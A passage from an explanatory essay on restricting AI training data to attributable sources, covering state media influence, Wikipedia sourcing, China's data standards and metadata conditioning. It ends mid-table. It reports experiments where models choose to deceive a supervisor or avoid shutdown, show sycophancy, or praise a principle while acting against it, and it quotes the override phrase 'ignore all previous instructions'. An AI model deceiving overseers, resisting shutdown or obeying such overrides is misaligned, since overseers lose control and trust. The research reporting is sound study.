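These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the list would remove a much smaller share of all sentences about each group. Of the other three filters, a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and two programs trained to detect abuse flagged both at nearly the same rate. Part of the gap may come from pornographic pages, which a list of sexual words will flag and which may mention some groups more than others.

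Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged, such as an explanation of how somebody examines the inside of a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences the automated systems disagreed on, so it doesn't show how often the filters are wrong in general. Two students also can't represent the range of people who might object to a passage.

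These filters flag offensive content, not missing provenance, so they are only partly comparable to an attribution rule. A signed article about transgender health could pass an attribution rule and still be flagged by the word list. But an attribution rule could also affect groups unequally, because people who fear harassment may write about their lives only under pseudonyms. The audit did not measure this effect, or how removing the flagged text would change a model's values.

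### How much lasts through post-training

The main objection to this evidence is that a developer can shape an assistant's conduct after pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models from American, French and Chinese laboratories before and after post-training. The researchers asked each model, in English, French and Chinese, to choose between answers to questions such as whose military action was justified. They found that geopolitical bias came from post-training, not pretraining, and that the language of the question could amplify it.

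The tendency to follow misleading cues also seems to come mainly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that before post-training, models almost never changed their answers to follow such a cue, such as an answer the user had suggested.

However, a model without post-training can be hard to question. It continues text and may answer erratically, so researchers may miss a preference that post-training later makes easier to see. In Ceron and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 leaned in the same political direction before and after post-training, which strengthened most of its positions. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) separates "deep" biases, which mostly come from pretraining and change little afterwards, from "shallow" ones, which grow through each later stage.

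Post-training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models showed little racial prejudice when a question stated someone's race, but a lot when the person's use of African American English implied it. The hidden prejudice was especially strong in models trained with human feedback. A developer who asked only direct questions could wrongly conclude that post-training had removed the bias.

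Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the text about AI in a model's corpus. To measure alignment, which here means whether an AI system acts as its developers intend, they gave 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as deceiving a supervisor or avoiding shutdown.

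Before post-training, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model trained without most discussion of AI, which was about 9% of the text, did so 31% of the time. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered the rate to 9%. In this case, adding a small amount of chosen text had a much larger effect than removing most discussion of AI.

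Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen the well-behaved examples. A model that had seen extra documents about AI misbehaving started out worse than the ordinary one but ended up better after post-training. They suggest that this may resemble the effect of adding 4chan text.

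The results may not apply to a realistic assistant. The invented documents dealt with many of the same situations as the test. The benefit of good examples carried over to a separate set of questions from textbooks, but the harm from bad examples did not. The models chose between two written answers rather than carrying out a task, and their post-training was much simpler than that of leading models.

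OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar to o4-mini. The researchers added about 340 million tokens of the documents after ordinary pretraining, then trained the model to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good and bad documents still had opposite effects, but the effects were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually produced similar results, and neither set made a clear difference when the model carried out tasks.

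This seriously challenges the idea that pretraining fixes an assistant's values, but it isn't a complete test. OpenAI added the documents only at a late stage, and the researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites other safety research in which behaviour learned during pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later.

Earlier text can influence a model's values most when the post-training examples fit more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how their developer wanted them to behave, then trained them on identical examples. The models could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

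Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence can be fragile. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for sharing trade fairly, then had it choose ships for trading runs. At first, in every post-training example, the choice that followed the charter also made the most money. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that clearly favoured profit. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

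In conversation, both versions still endorsed the charter at similar rates. A model can therefore keep calling a principle good after post-training has taught it to act differently. The test used an invented charter and relatively little text about it, so it doesn't show that 164 examples could reverse an attitude found throughout trillions of tokens.

These experiments suggest that post-training could correct many of the slants that an attribution rule introduces, if the developer knows about them. It is less likely to correct an omission that nobody has noticed. A developer could train a model to discuss protests fairly, but if every source in the corpus left out the killings of June 1989, that training would not teach the model that the killings had happened.

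The sources used in post-training therefore deserve as much attention as those used in pretraining. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example conversations largely set a model's stances on contested questions, and that later training on commonly used datasets of answers labeled better or worse barely changed them. If a rule covered only the pretraining corpus, a developer could choose every book and article carefully and still shape the assistant's opinions with conversations of unknown origin.

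Values can also enter through the reward model, a separate model that scores an assistant's answers during post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that these models keep value biases from their own pretraining. A developer who trained an assistant on attributable text but scored its answers with a model trained on the ordinary web could bring back some of the web's values. In a similar way, Claude's grading led an early version of talkie to write in listicles.

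## Would strict rules entrench the views of established institutions?

An attribution rule would also change whose words a model learns from. Ministries, companies and newspapers put their names to nearly everything they publish, while many people who describe events online use nicknames. A model trained only on attributable sources might therefore describe events much as those institutions do.

The argument is that established institutions can most easily put a checkable name to a text, because doing so takes money, status or safety. If a developer required names, these institutions' share of the corpus would rise. A model's views tend to follow the make-up of its corpus, so its answers would favour the institutions' accounts. People would then copy those answers into articles and reports that they sign, which would become training text for the next model. No experiment has tested the whole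 sequence, though there is evidence about most of it.

### How a rule shifts the balance

Suppose 100 documents describe a protest at which police shot a student. Twenty are official, and all of these name an author or publisher. The other 80 are personal accounts, and 8 of them carry a name that somebody can check. A rule requiring a checkable name would raise the official share from 20% to 71% (20 of the 28 remaining documents).

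In general, if official documents make up a share *s* of the corpus, and the rule admits a fraction *a* of them and a fraction *b* of everything else, their new share is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). For a given *s*, this depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not on how much text the rule removes. A rule that admitted 10% of official documents and 1% of personal ones would discard far more text and still produce a share of 71%. If half the personal accounts had names, the official share would reach only 33%.

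A developer could restore the original balance by using each of the eight signed accounts ten times, but the people who signed may differ from the 72 who didn't. For example, a foreign visitor can usually describe a shooting under their own name, while someone who lives opposite the police station may be afraid to.

### Who can afford to be citable

Some countries publish far more books per person than others. According to *People are Knowledge* (Krishna, 2011), British publishers produced one book for every 372 people in 2005, compared with one for every 7,869 in South Africa and roughly one for every 11,000 in India. These figures don't measure the quality of the books, and the web has since made publishing cheaper, but a web page that costs nothing to publish would still fail at the vetting level.

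Safety is harder to buy. A company's press office can deny a fraud without any of the risks that a named whistleblower takes.

However, some institutions would find a rule easier to meet than others. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has good reason to refuse an open licence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, observe that state-owned outlets have escaped the financial pressure on independent newspapers and often leave their articles free to read. A rule at the licence level could therefore give publishers who want to spread their text an advantage over those who need to sell it.

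China already gives away training data on a large scale. Pierson and Wang report in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory offers WanJuan, a dataset designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values", in Chinese and five other languages. A committee of China's internet regulator has released 50 billion tokens of officially approved text, according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. That is about a ninth the size of the filtered Common Pile.

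In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled Aocang, a scientific corpus covering all major disciplines, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Much of it may be accurate and useful, and a developer who accepted only vetted text would have few alternatives as broad.

### State media in ordinary training data

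State media outlets such as Russia's RT and China's *People's Daily* are fully attributable. A developer could exclude the *People's Daily* at the vetting level only by reading "accountable" strictly, on the grounds that its editors answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to be sued or criticized by a rival publication.

Waight and colleagues investigated how far such text already influences language models. They began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government-written scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, for wording that overlapped with these articles.

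About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. An attribution rule would probably exclude many of the copies on other sites, but it would keep the originals and other official pages. Chinese government and court websites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. If a rule admitted all of those documents and one in twenty of the rest (a figure invented for illustration), their share would rise to about 25%.

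A genuine byline can also hide who wrote a text. Some of the scripted articles ran in commercial newspapers, so a developer who checked the newspaper's identity would find nothing wrong.

Commercial models have probably trained on this material. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave the first ten words to versions of GPT and Claude. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

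To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same post-training in English.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China was a democratic country.

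This experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause the change, but the proportion of state media was unrealistically high. During that last stage of pretraining, when new text may have the most influence, the model trained only on scripted articles, which would be a small part of a normal corpus. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable, and the English post-training did not specifically try to correct the slant.

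In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. When the questions concerned China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. This test can't isolate the effect of state media, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English.

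Finally, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, including Norway and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, the answer in the national language was more likely to be the more favourable of the two. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable to the government.

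The comparison is correlational, and countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much people have written in their languages. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese in place of English, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself. These checks rule out some other explanations, such as a general tendency to write more positively in certain languages, but they can't show that state control caused the pattern.

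State media gained this influence without any attribution rule, through training data that developers had collected from the open web. Censorship had already removed much of the criticism that might have balanced it, as it had from Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia Yang and Roberts studied. An attribution rule in a country with such censorship would therefore widen an existing imbalance.

### How a model's answers become citable text

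The last step of the argument has the least evidence. Waight and colleagues found that half of a sample of political questions people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese were requests for text to use in school essays or at work. A student who hands in such an essay becomes its named author. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that, by mid-2024, eleven major media outlets had set up studios for AI-generated content or helped build AI models as part of China's AI strategy.

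Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, told Pierson and Wang that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". Readers might judge an answer differently if they knew it came from the *People's Daily*. When somebody publishes the answer under their own name, it appears to a later developer to come from a new, independent source.

None of this shows how often such text returns to a corpus or how much it changes the next model. The cycle may also leave the imbalance unchanged. If the model in the example gave the official account 71% of the time, signed articles based on its answers would give it at the same rate, and the next corpus would have the same balance as the last.

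The official share would grow only if models gave the more common account more often than their corpus did. This is plausible, because even the strongest model that Pan and colleagues tested gave both versions of a disputed fact only about half the time. If half of the next corpus came from a model that always gave the official account, and the other half kept the old balance, the official share would rise from 71% to 86%.

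### Wikipedia's sourcing rule

Wikipedia, which has required published sources for more than twenty years, is the longest-running test of such a rule. The rule applies to the statements in its articles, and contributors may use pseudonyms. Steven Walling of the Wikimedia Foundation explained the policy in WDIY's *Wikipedia Policies Limit Editing Haymarket Bombing* (2012): "We're not going to rely on individuals".

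The Haymarket case shows what happens when an expert disagrees with the published consensus. On May 4, 1886, somebody threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago, and seven policemen died. A court convicted eight anarchists of conspiracy. The state hanged four, and a later governor of Illinois pardoned the survivors and criticised the trial. Many historians have called the trial a travesty, and Wikipedia's article stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting any defendant to the bombing.

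Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University, had read the trial records. He told NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012) that 118 witnesses had testified and that the evidence included chemical analysis, though this doesn't settle whether the convictions were justified. In 2009 he deleted the sentence and cited the testimony, but other editors restored the sentence within minutes because Wikipedia's policy favors published histories over an editor's own reading of court documents.

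In 2011 he published a book on the trial and tried again, but the change lasted five minutes. This time an editor objected that he was replacing a majority view with a minority one, contrary to Wikipedia's "undue weight" policy, which limits the space that articles give to less popular views.

Messer-Kruse described the dispute in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in February 2012. Within about two weeks, volunteers had removed the line about the lack of evidence and made other changes he had suggested, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012). By October the Wikipedia article also included his interpretation, below those of other historians.

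Some Wikipedia editors thought the rule had worked in this case. In comments on Skomorokh's *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (2012), one noted that Messer-Kruse had made only about a dozen edits in 2009 and another dozen in 2011. Another noted that he had tried to cite a blog, and a third had trouble matching his account to the page's recorded history. Andrew Lih, who wrote a book about Wikipedia, told NPR that its volunteers are not experts who can assess trial documents in detail.

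Historians who sympathised with the anarchists held the established view in this case, and much of the evidence against it came from a court. A sourcing rule can therefore protect whichever account already has the most published support, which isn't always the state's.

A training corpus could have the same effect without any policy on minority views. An author rule that accepts courts as authors would admit both the court transcript and Messer-Kruse's book, but histories that repeat the older account would outnumber them. Wikipedia's editors could argue about the sentence in public and then delete it, whereas a historian who finds the same mistake in a model has no page to edit. Messer-Kruse doubted that everyone could get even Wikipedia changed by lobbying from outside, as he had.

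For many local subjects, nobody has published anything an editor could cite. In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, worked with Wikipedia editors in Hindi, Malayalam and Northern Sotho to test what they called oral citations. They recorded people explaining things they knew from experience, so that articles could cite the interviews. Krishna compares this to anthropologists' fieldwork and suggests that editors interview several people with different views.

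The proposal conflicted with Wikipedia's ban on original research, because an editor who records an interview helps create the source. Eleven years later, it had not become normal practice. After a 2022 summit in Berlin, Wikispore's *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge* listed the project's stage as "Brainstorming / Exploring".

Small communities got around the problem by applying the rule less strictly than it was written. Krishna reports that many articles in these languages, especially on local subjects, had no citations at all, because the editors had written down what people around them knew. A developer who enforced the rule with software would make no such exceptions.

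It is hard to tell how much accuracy Wikipedia has gained in return. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 science entries, and they found about four errors per Wikipedia article and three per *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article. Britannica's publisher disputed the comparison. Wikipedia's low rate of support for Kremlin narratives in the study by Tonneau and colleagues is also encouraging. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities, praises Wikipedia's accuracy overall but warns that short articles can be "total garbage", according to doc.surf's *Reliability of Wikipedia*.

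None of these comparisons includes a version of Wikipedia without the sourcing rule. Some of the accuracy must come from the roughly 40,000 active editors who check one another's work, and a developer who copied the rule would not gain those editors.

### China's rule on training data

China already has a rule on the sourcing of training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for AI services offered to the public, took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion. Its American translators say it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

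Developers must keep records of the text they collect, comply with open licences and not collect from websites that have barred crawlers. When they buy data, they need a contract and evidence from the supplier about the data's source, quality and safety. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires each sample to have a label giving the web address, or the name of the dataset and the organisation behind it, or an identifier for the user who supplied the text.

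Neither standard requires a named author. A pseudonymous forum post can pass if the developer records its web address and the site allows crawling, so in some respects these provenance requirements are looser than the licence level.

Most of the political control comes from limits on content. Before collecting text, a developer must sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". An appendix defines this through 29 types of risk, which include pornography, ethnic discrimination and copyright infringement, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image.

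The limit applies to a whole source, which can be an entire web domain. If 6% of the posts on a forum fell into the forbidden categories, the developer would have to exclude all its posts, including those about cooking and car repairs. If the figure were 4%, the developer could keep the forum but would still have to filter out the forbidden posts.

A developer who uses foreign text must combine it with a reasonable proportion of domestic text. The companion standard also requires at least two sources for each type of data, each supplying at least 1%. Two state newspapers would seem to meet that requirement, although they may print the same article.

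Provenance records make limits on content easier to enforce. An inspector who finds a forbidden passage can trace it to a website and tell the developer to remove everything from that site. Developers can use the same records to trace and remove planted text, so the effect depends on who decides what is unacceptable.

Chinese officials may want to go further. Their December 2025 draft rules for chatbots that imitate people called for training data that conforms to "core socialist values" (gmt8press, 2025).

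No one has yet measured the standards' effect well. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese models and foreign models built on them, and found official guidance in answers from all ten companies. Waight and colleagues judged DeepSeek-R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions, but DeepSeek released that model before the standards took effect. Post-training and filters on the finished service could also explain much of the difference.

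### Institutions that disagree

The worked example treats the official documents as if they shared one opinion, but such documents often disagree. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, the case about Georgia's legal notes, four of the nine Supreme Court justices published signed dissents. Newspapers and Panama's president likewise disagreed about the Panama Papers. A corpus of vetted text can therefore contain a lot of dissent.

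Institutions can also correct themselves quickly. Messer-Kruse observed that a scholar can change an audience's mind at a single conference. Publishers of academic encyclopedias commissioned articles from him while Wikipedia's editors were still rejecting his changes. Anonymous websites may never correct a mistake, and their readers have nobody to complain to.

The comparison of 37 countries supports this reply. Where the press was free, the models' answers about a government were not noticeably more favorable in its own language, and were sometimes more critical. Waight and colleagues connect this to research suggesting that competing news outlets create a demand for negative news. In such a country, a rule that increased the share of professional journalism in the training data might make a model's answers more critical of the government.

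Some institutional influence is also welcome. In a smaller study of countries' vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health communication influences models too. Most parents would probably prefer a model that repeats the official schedule to one that averages it with anonymous opinions.

Even when institutions disagree, they leave gaps, because they tend to argue about matters that somebody with a public position has raised. Two newspapers may take opposite sides on prison funding while neither prints what prisoners say about the guards. When officials and a leading newspaper make the same mistake, as they did over Iraq's aluminium tubes, signed text offers less protection against error than the number of sources suggests.

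### Unsigned text that governments write

Supporters of a strict rule can also object that unsigned text doesn't necessarily come from ordinary people. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Propagandists can fill websites cheaply, as the Pravda network has shown. A company can likewise pay people to praise its products under invented names.

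Suppose that, in the worked example, government employees wrote 40 of the 80 "personal" accounts under false names. The government's real share of the documents would then be 60%, not 20%. A rule that checked names would remove all 40 fabricated accounts, but if only a tenth of the genuine witnesses had signed, it would also remove 36 of the 40 genuine ones. The government's share would rise to 20 of the remaining 24 documents, or 83%.

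The rule would have stopped the deception but still increased the official account's advantage. It would help the genuine witnesses only if far more of them could sign their names. A government might also respond by ordering real employees to post under their own names, and those posts would satisfy the rule.

### Where entrenchment would follow

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. Under an attribution rule, influence would also depend on who can sign what they write. The table varies the police shooting example and assumes, for simplicity, that every witness criticises the police. All the figures are invented.

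| Circumstances | Critical documents without the rule | Critical documents with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half the institutions criticise the police, and 8 of 80 witnesses sign | 90 of 100 (90%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| All the institutions defend the police, and 8 of 80 witnesses sign | 80 of 100 (80%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| All the institutions defend the police, and 1 of 80 witnesses signs | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
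| The same, but foreign reporters also sign 10 articles that quote unnamed witnesses | 90 of 110 (82%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Critics' share falls in every row, but they remain the majority where institutions disagree. The government's account becomes the majority one when the government controls the institutions and frightens most witnesses into silence or anonymity. A foreign developer could then entrench that account unintentionally by applying the same rule to every country.

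The result in the last row depends on accepting attributed reports. Without them, the critical share could fall back towards 5%.

Foreign reporting helps less if it appears in another language. A reporter who interviews exiles from Turkmenistan will probably publish in English or Russian, and the experiments with Persian suggest that a model may not use what it learns in those languages when it answers in Turkmen.

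## Could a model keep unattributed text and still weigh it properly?

In the police shooting example, a rule requiring checkable names removed 72 of the 80 personal accounts. Any of those witnesses might be lying or mistaken, but their accounts are still evidence. A developer could keep them and try to train a model to give each account the weight it deserves.

### What a weak report is worth

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Somebody then posts an anonymous report of a kind that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the report triples the odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

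| Evidence the model may use | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None, because a rule excludes anonymous reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One anonymous report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Reports are independent if none of the writers relied on another or on a shared source. When the reports are independent, excluding them leaves the probability at 10%, although the evidence supports 75%.

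Mistaking copies for independent reports can be worse than excluding them. With ten copies, someone who made that mistake would be 99.98% sure of a claim that deserves 25% confidence, while someone who excluded the copies would stay at 10%. A developer who can't detect copies therefore has a good reason to exclude anonymous text, especially on topics that propagandists have flooded.

Exclusion does more harm when it removes only one side's evidence. Suppose a ministry denies the claim, and would be half as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. The denial alone lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. With three independent reports as well, the probability would be 60%.

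### Telling copies from independent witnesses

To use this calculation, a developer needs to know how often such reports are right and whether they are independent. Independence is harder to judge because it depends on how the writers got their information. The 216 typed copies of an issue of the *Chronicle of Current Events* were one report. Forum posts by twenty patients describing the same side effect may be twenty independent reports, or some of the patients may have noticed the symptom only after reading about it.

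Software can catch simple copying by comparing the wording, but anyone can now ask a language model to rewrite one story a hundred times, which makes the copies harder to catch. Checkable names help show that two accounts come from different people, but not that those people learned the facts separately. When Vice President Cheney cited the *New York Times* on Iraq's aluminium tubes, the newspaper seemed to support the government's claim independently, but it had got the story from officials.

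If a reader thinks three reports are equally likely to be independent or copies, the right probability is 50%, halfway between 75% and 25%.

Ordinary pretraining includes no such step. Developers usually remove near-identical documents, but a claim that appears in many different wordings still gets more training than one that appears once.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether finished models distinguish copies from separate sources in text they are given. They showed 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or product. Each table named an invented source. When one source was a government agency and the other was a social media user, the models tended to choose the agency's version.

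The researchers then showed the user's table twice under the same username, and all 13 models now favoured the user's version. The repetition shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as adding an identical table from a second user (34 points). When the researchers instead put both usernames above a single table, preferences shifted by only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency. The models were therefore responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it.

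Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. In one small model, further training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The test used exact copies, and reworded ones would be harder to recognise. The models were released in 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so newer models may do better.

### Putting the source before each document

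A model has a better chance of weighing sources if its training data identifies them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to do this, called MeCo.

For the first 90% of pretraining, each document begins with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model reads this label but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of pretraining omits the labels, because people who use the model won't normally supply one. This stage is essential because a model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

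The table gives the average scores on the same benchmarks for models of four sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary pretraining | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

The gains are small, but the labels add almost no computation. At 1.6 billion parameters, a MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The team trained each model only once, so the difference at 600 million parameters may be due to chance.

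Better scores don't prove that the models learned which sites are reliable. When Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7. A model may still learn which strings mark reliable sites, because documents with those strings help it predict other documents. But the labels may also have helped just by sorting the text into groups. Gao and colleagues consider both explanations plausible.

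The labels have to be quite specific. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a follow-up study, found that full web addresses let a model match a 100-billion-token training run after 60 billion tokens, but quality scores and broad topics brought no gain. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that finer quality scores gave the same speed-up as addresses. Scores rounded to three grades still made no difference when placed before the document, though they helped somewhat when placed after it for the model to predict.

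This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to mark each document with one of the four provenance levels, since four levels are hardly finer than three. A site name can also be too broad, because every 4chan post would carry the same label whether it contained the superpermutation proof or a string of insults.

### When labels make a model worse

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that labels can also do harm. They used artificial grammars (sets of rules for producing strings of symbols) to control exactly what each label revealed. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined a string's grammar, so there were 32 possible combinations.

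They trained small models with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. When they used labels, they attached them to about half of the training strings. They then gave each model the beginning of a new, unlabeled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

| Choices revealed by training labels | Correct after 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
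|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels were worse at working out the grammar from a few symbols, and they failed when they had little other information. With longer prompts, some did slightly better than the model trained without labels.

A short question to a chatbot is closer to the five-symbol case. Gao and colleagues put five worked examples before each benchmark question, which gave the models plenty of context, so their main results don't settle whether MeCo has this weakness. But real text differs from these grammars, and MeCo ends with a stage without labels, so a collapse to 0% seems unlikely.

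MeCo doesn't address most of the reasons for a strict rule. The developer still copies text without permission and still trains on whatever attackers have planted. Training a model with each document's site also doesn't make it cite the document in an answer, although Fan, Hashemi and colleagues mention earlier work that attached identifiers to documents so that a model could cite them. The labels are attractive mainly because they let a developer keep anonymous text and still give the model some information about where it came from.

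### Recording claims as claims

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, propose changing what a model learns from a document. Their design, Scientist AI, is mainly meant to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would treat sources.

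Software would first turn each text into two kinds of records. It would record direct measurements, the results of running a program, and proved statements as facts, and almost everything else as "communication acts", which are records that somebody said something. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists what such a record contains: who said it, where, when, and whether they were making a claim. The record can be true even when the claim is false, as when the system records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

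During training, the system would treat the truth of each claim as an unknown that might help explain why somebody made it. The claim could also be a mistake or a lie. The finished system would estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of predicting the next token.

If this worked, it would amount to the calculation in the table of odds. The system would store three anonymous posts as three records and could then compare two explanations. Either the claim is true and three people noticed, or one person posted it and the others copied. The dates and wording of the posts would help show which is more likely.

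Bengio and colleagues define a communication act as something a "named agent" uttered, which makes anonymous text awkward to handle but not necessarily unusable. Their Flat Earth example names an organisation's web page rather than a person, and a developer could similarly record that an unidentified user posted on 4chan in September 2011. The system couldn't tell which other posts the same person wrote, so it would have to rely on how accurate unnamed users of that site tend to be instead of the writer's own track record. A consistent pseudonym such as "Buckhead" would partly solve this problem.

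The missing name would matter less for a result that someone has checked, such as the superpermutation proof, because the model could treat the result as a fact.

### What the Scientist AI paper proves

The central safety theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the share of possible predictors that are dangerous, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but the theorem doesn't prove this. According to a separate result, with enough computation, the system's estimates of observable statements would approach the probabilities that its data and starting assumptions justify. Those probabilities can still be wrong if the data are poor.

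Bengio and colleagues' approach to unattributed text depends on two assumptions, which they acknowledge need testing. The first is that when many people make a claim, its truth will tend to be a simple explanation of why they do. This is plausible for a football result but doubtful where a government tells newspapers what to print, because the government's instructions then explain the matching articles better, and the system would need to discover those instructions. The second is that a system trained on clear facts from science can apply the difference between facts and claims to subjects where almost all the text is hearsay.

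They also specify what the text-sorting software must achieve, but don't provide a finished method. Running such software over trillions of tokens could take a lot of computing. When Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model label each document in their corpus with a topic of a few words, the job took about as much computing as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Scientist AI would do more for honesty than for the other goals behind a strict rule. The developer would still need permission to use copyrighted text. The argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the system, so it offers no guarantee against a determined attacker. Scientist AI might still make some attacks harder. LawZero expects the system to treat an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" only as something somebody wrote, though it says this needs more study.

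### Keeping doubtful text in a separate store

A developer can also train on text that meets the rule and let the model look up the rest. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SILO Language Models* with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on public domain text and material under permissive software licences. They put text with greater legal risk, such as news and copyrighted books, in a searchable store.

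For each token in the store, the system saves a list of numbers that represents the preceding text. When the model writes, the system computes the same kind of list for the text so far, finds the closest matches in the store, and blends the tokens that followed them with the model's own prediction. Min and colleagues also tried adding a whole retrieved passage to the prompt, but this helped less.

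The table compares the perplexity of SILO with that of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with greater legal risk. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Test text | SILO without the store | SILO with the store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
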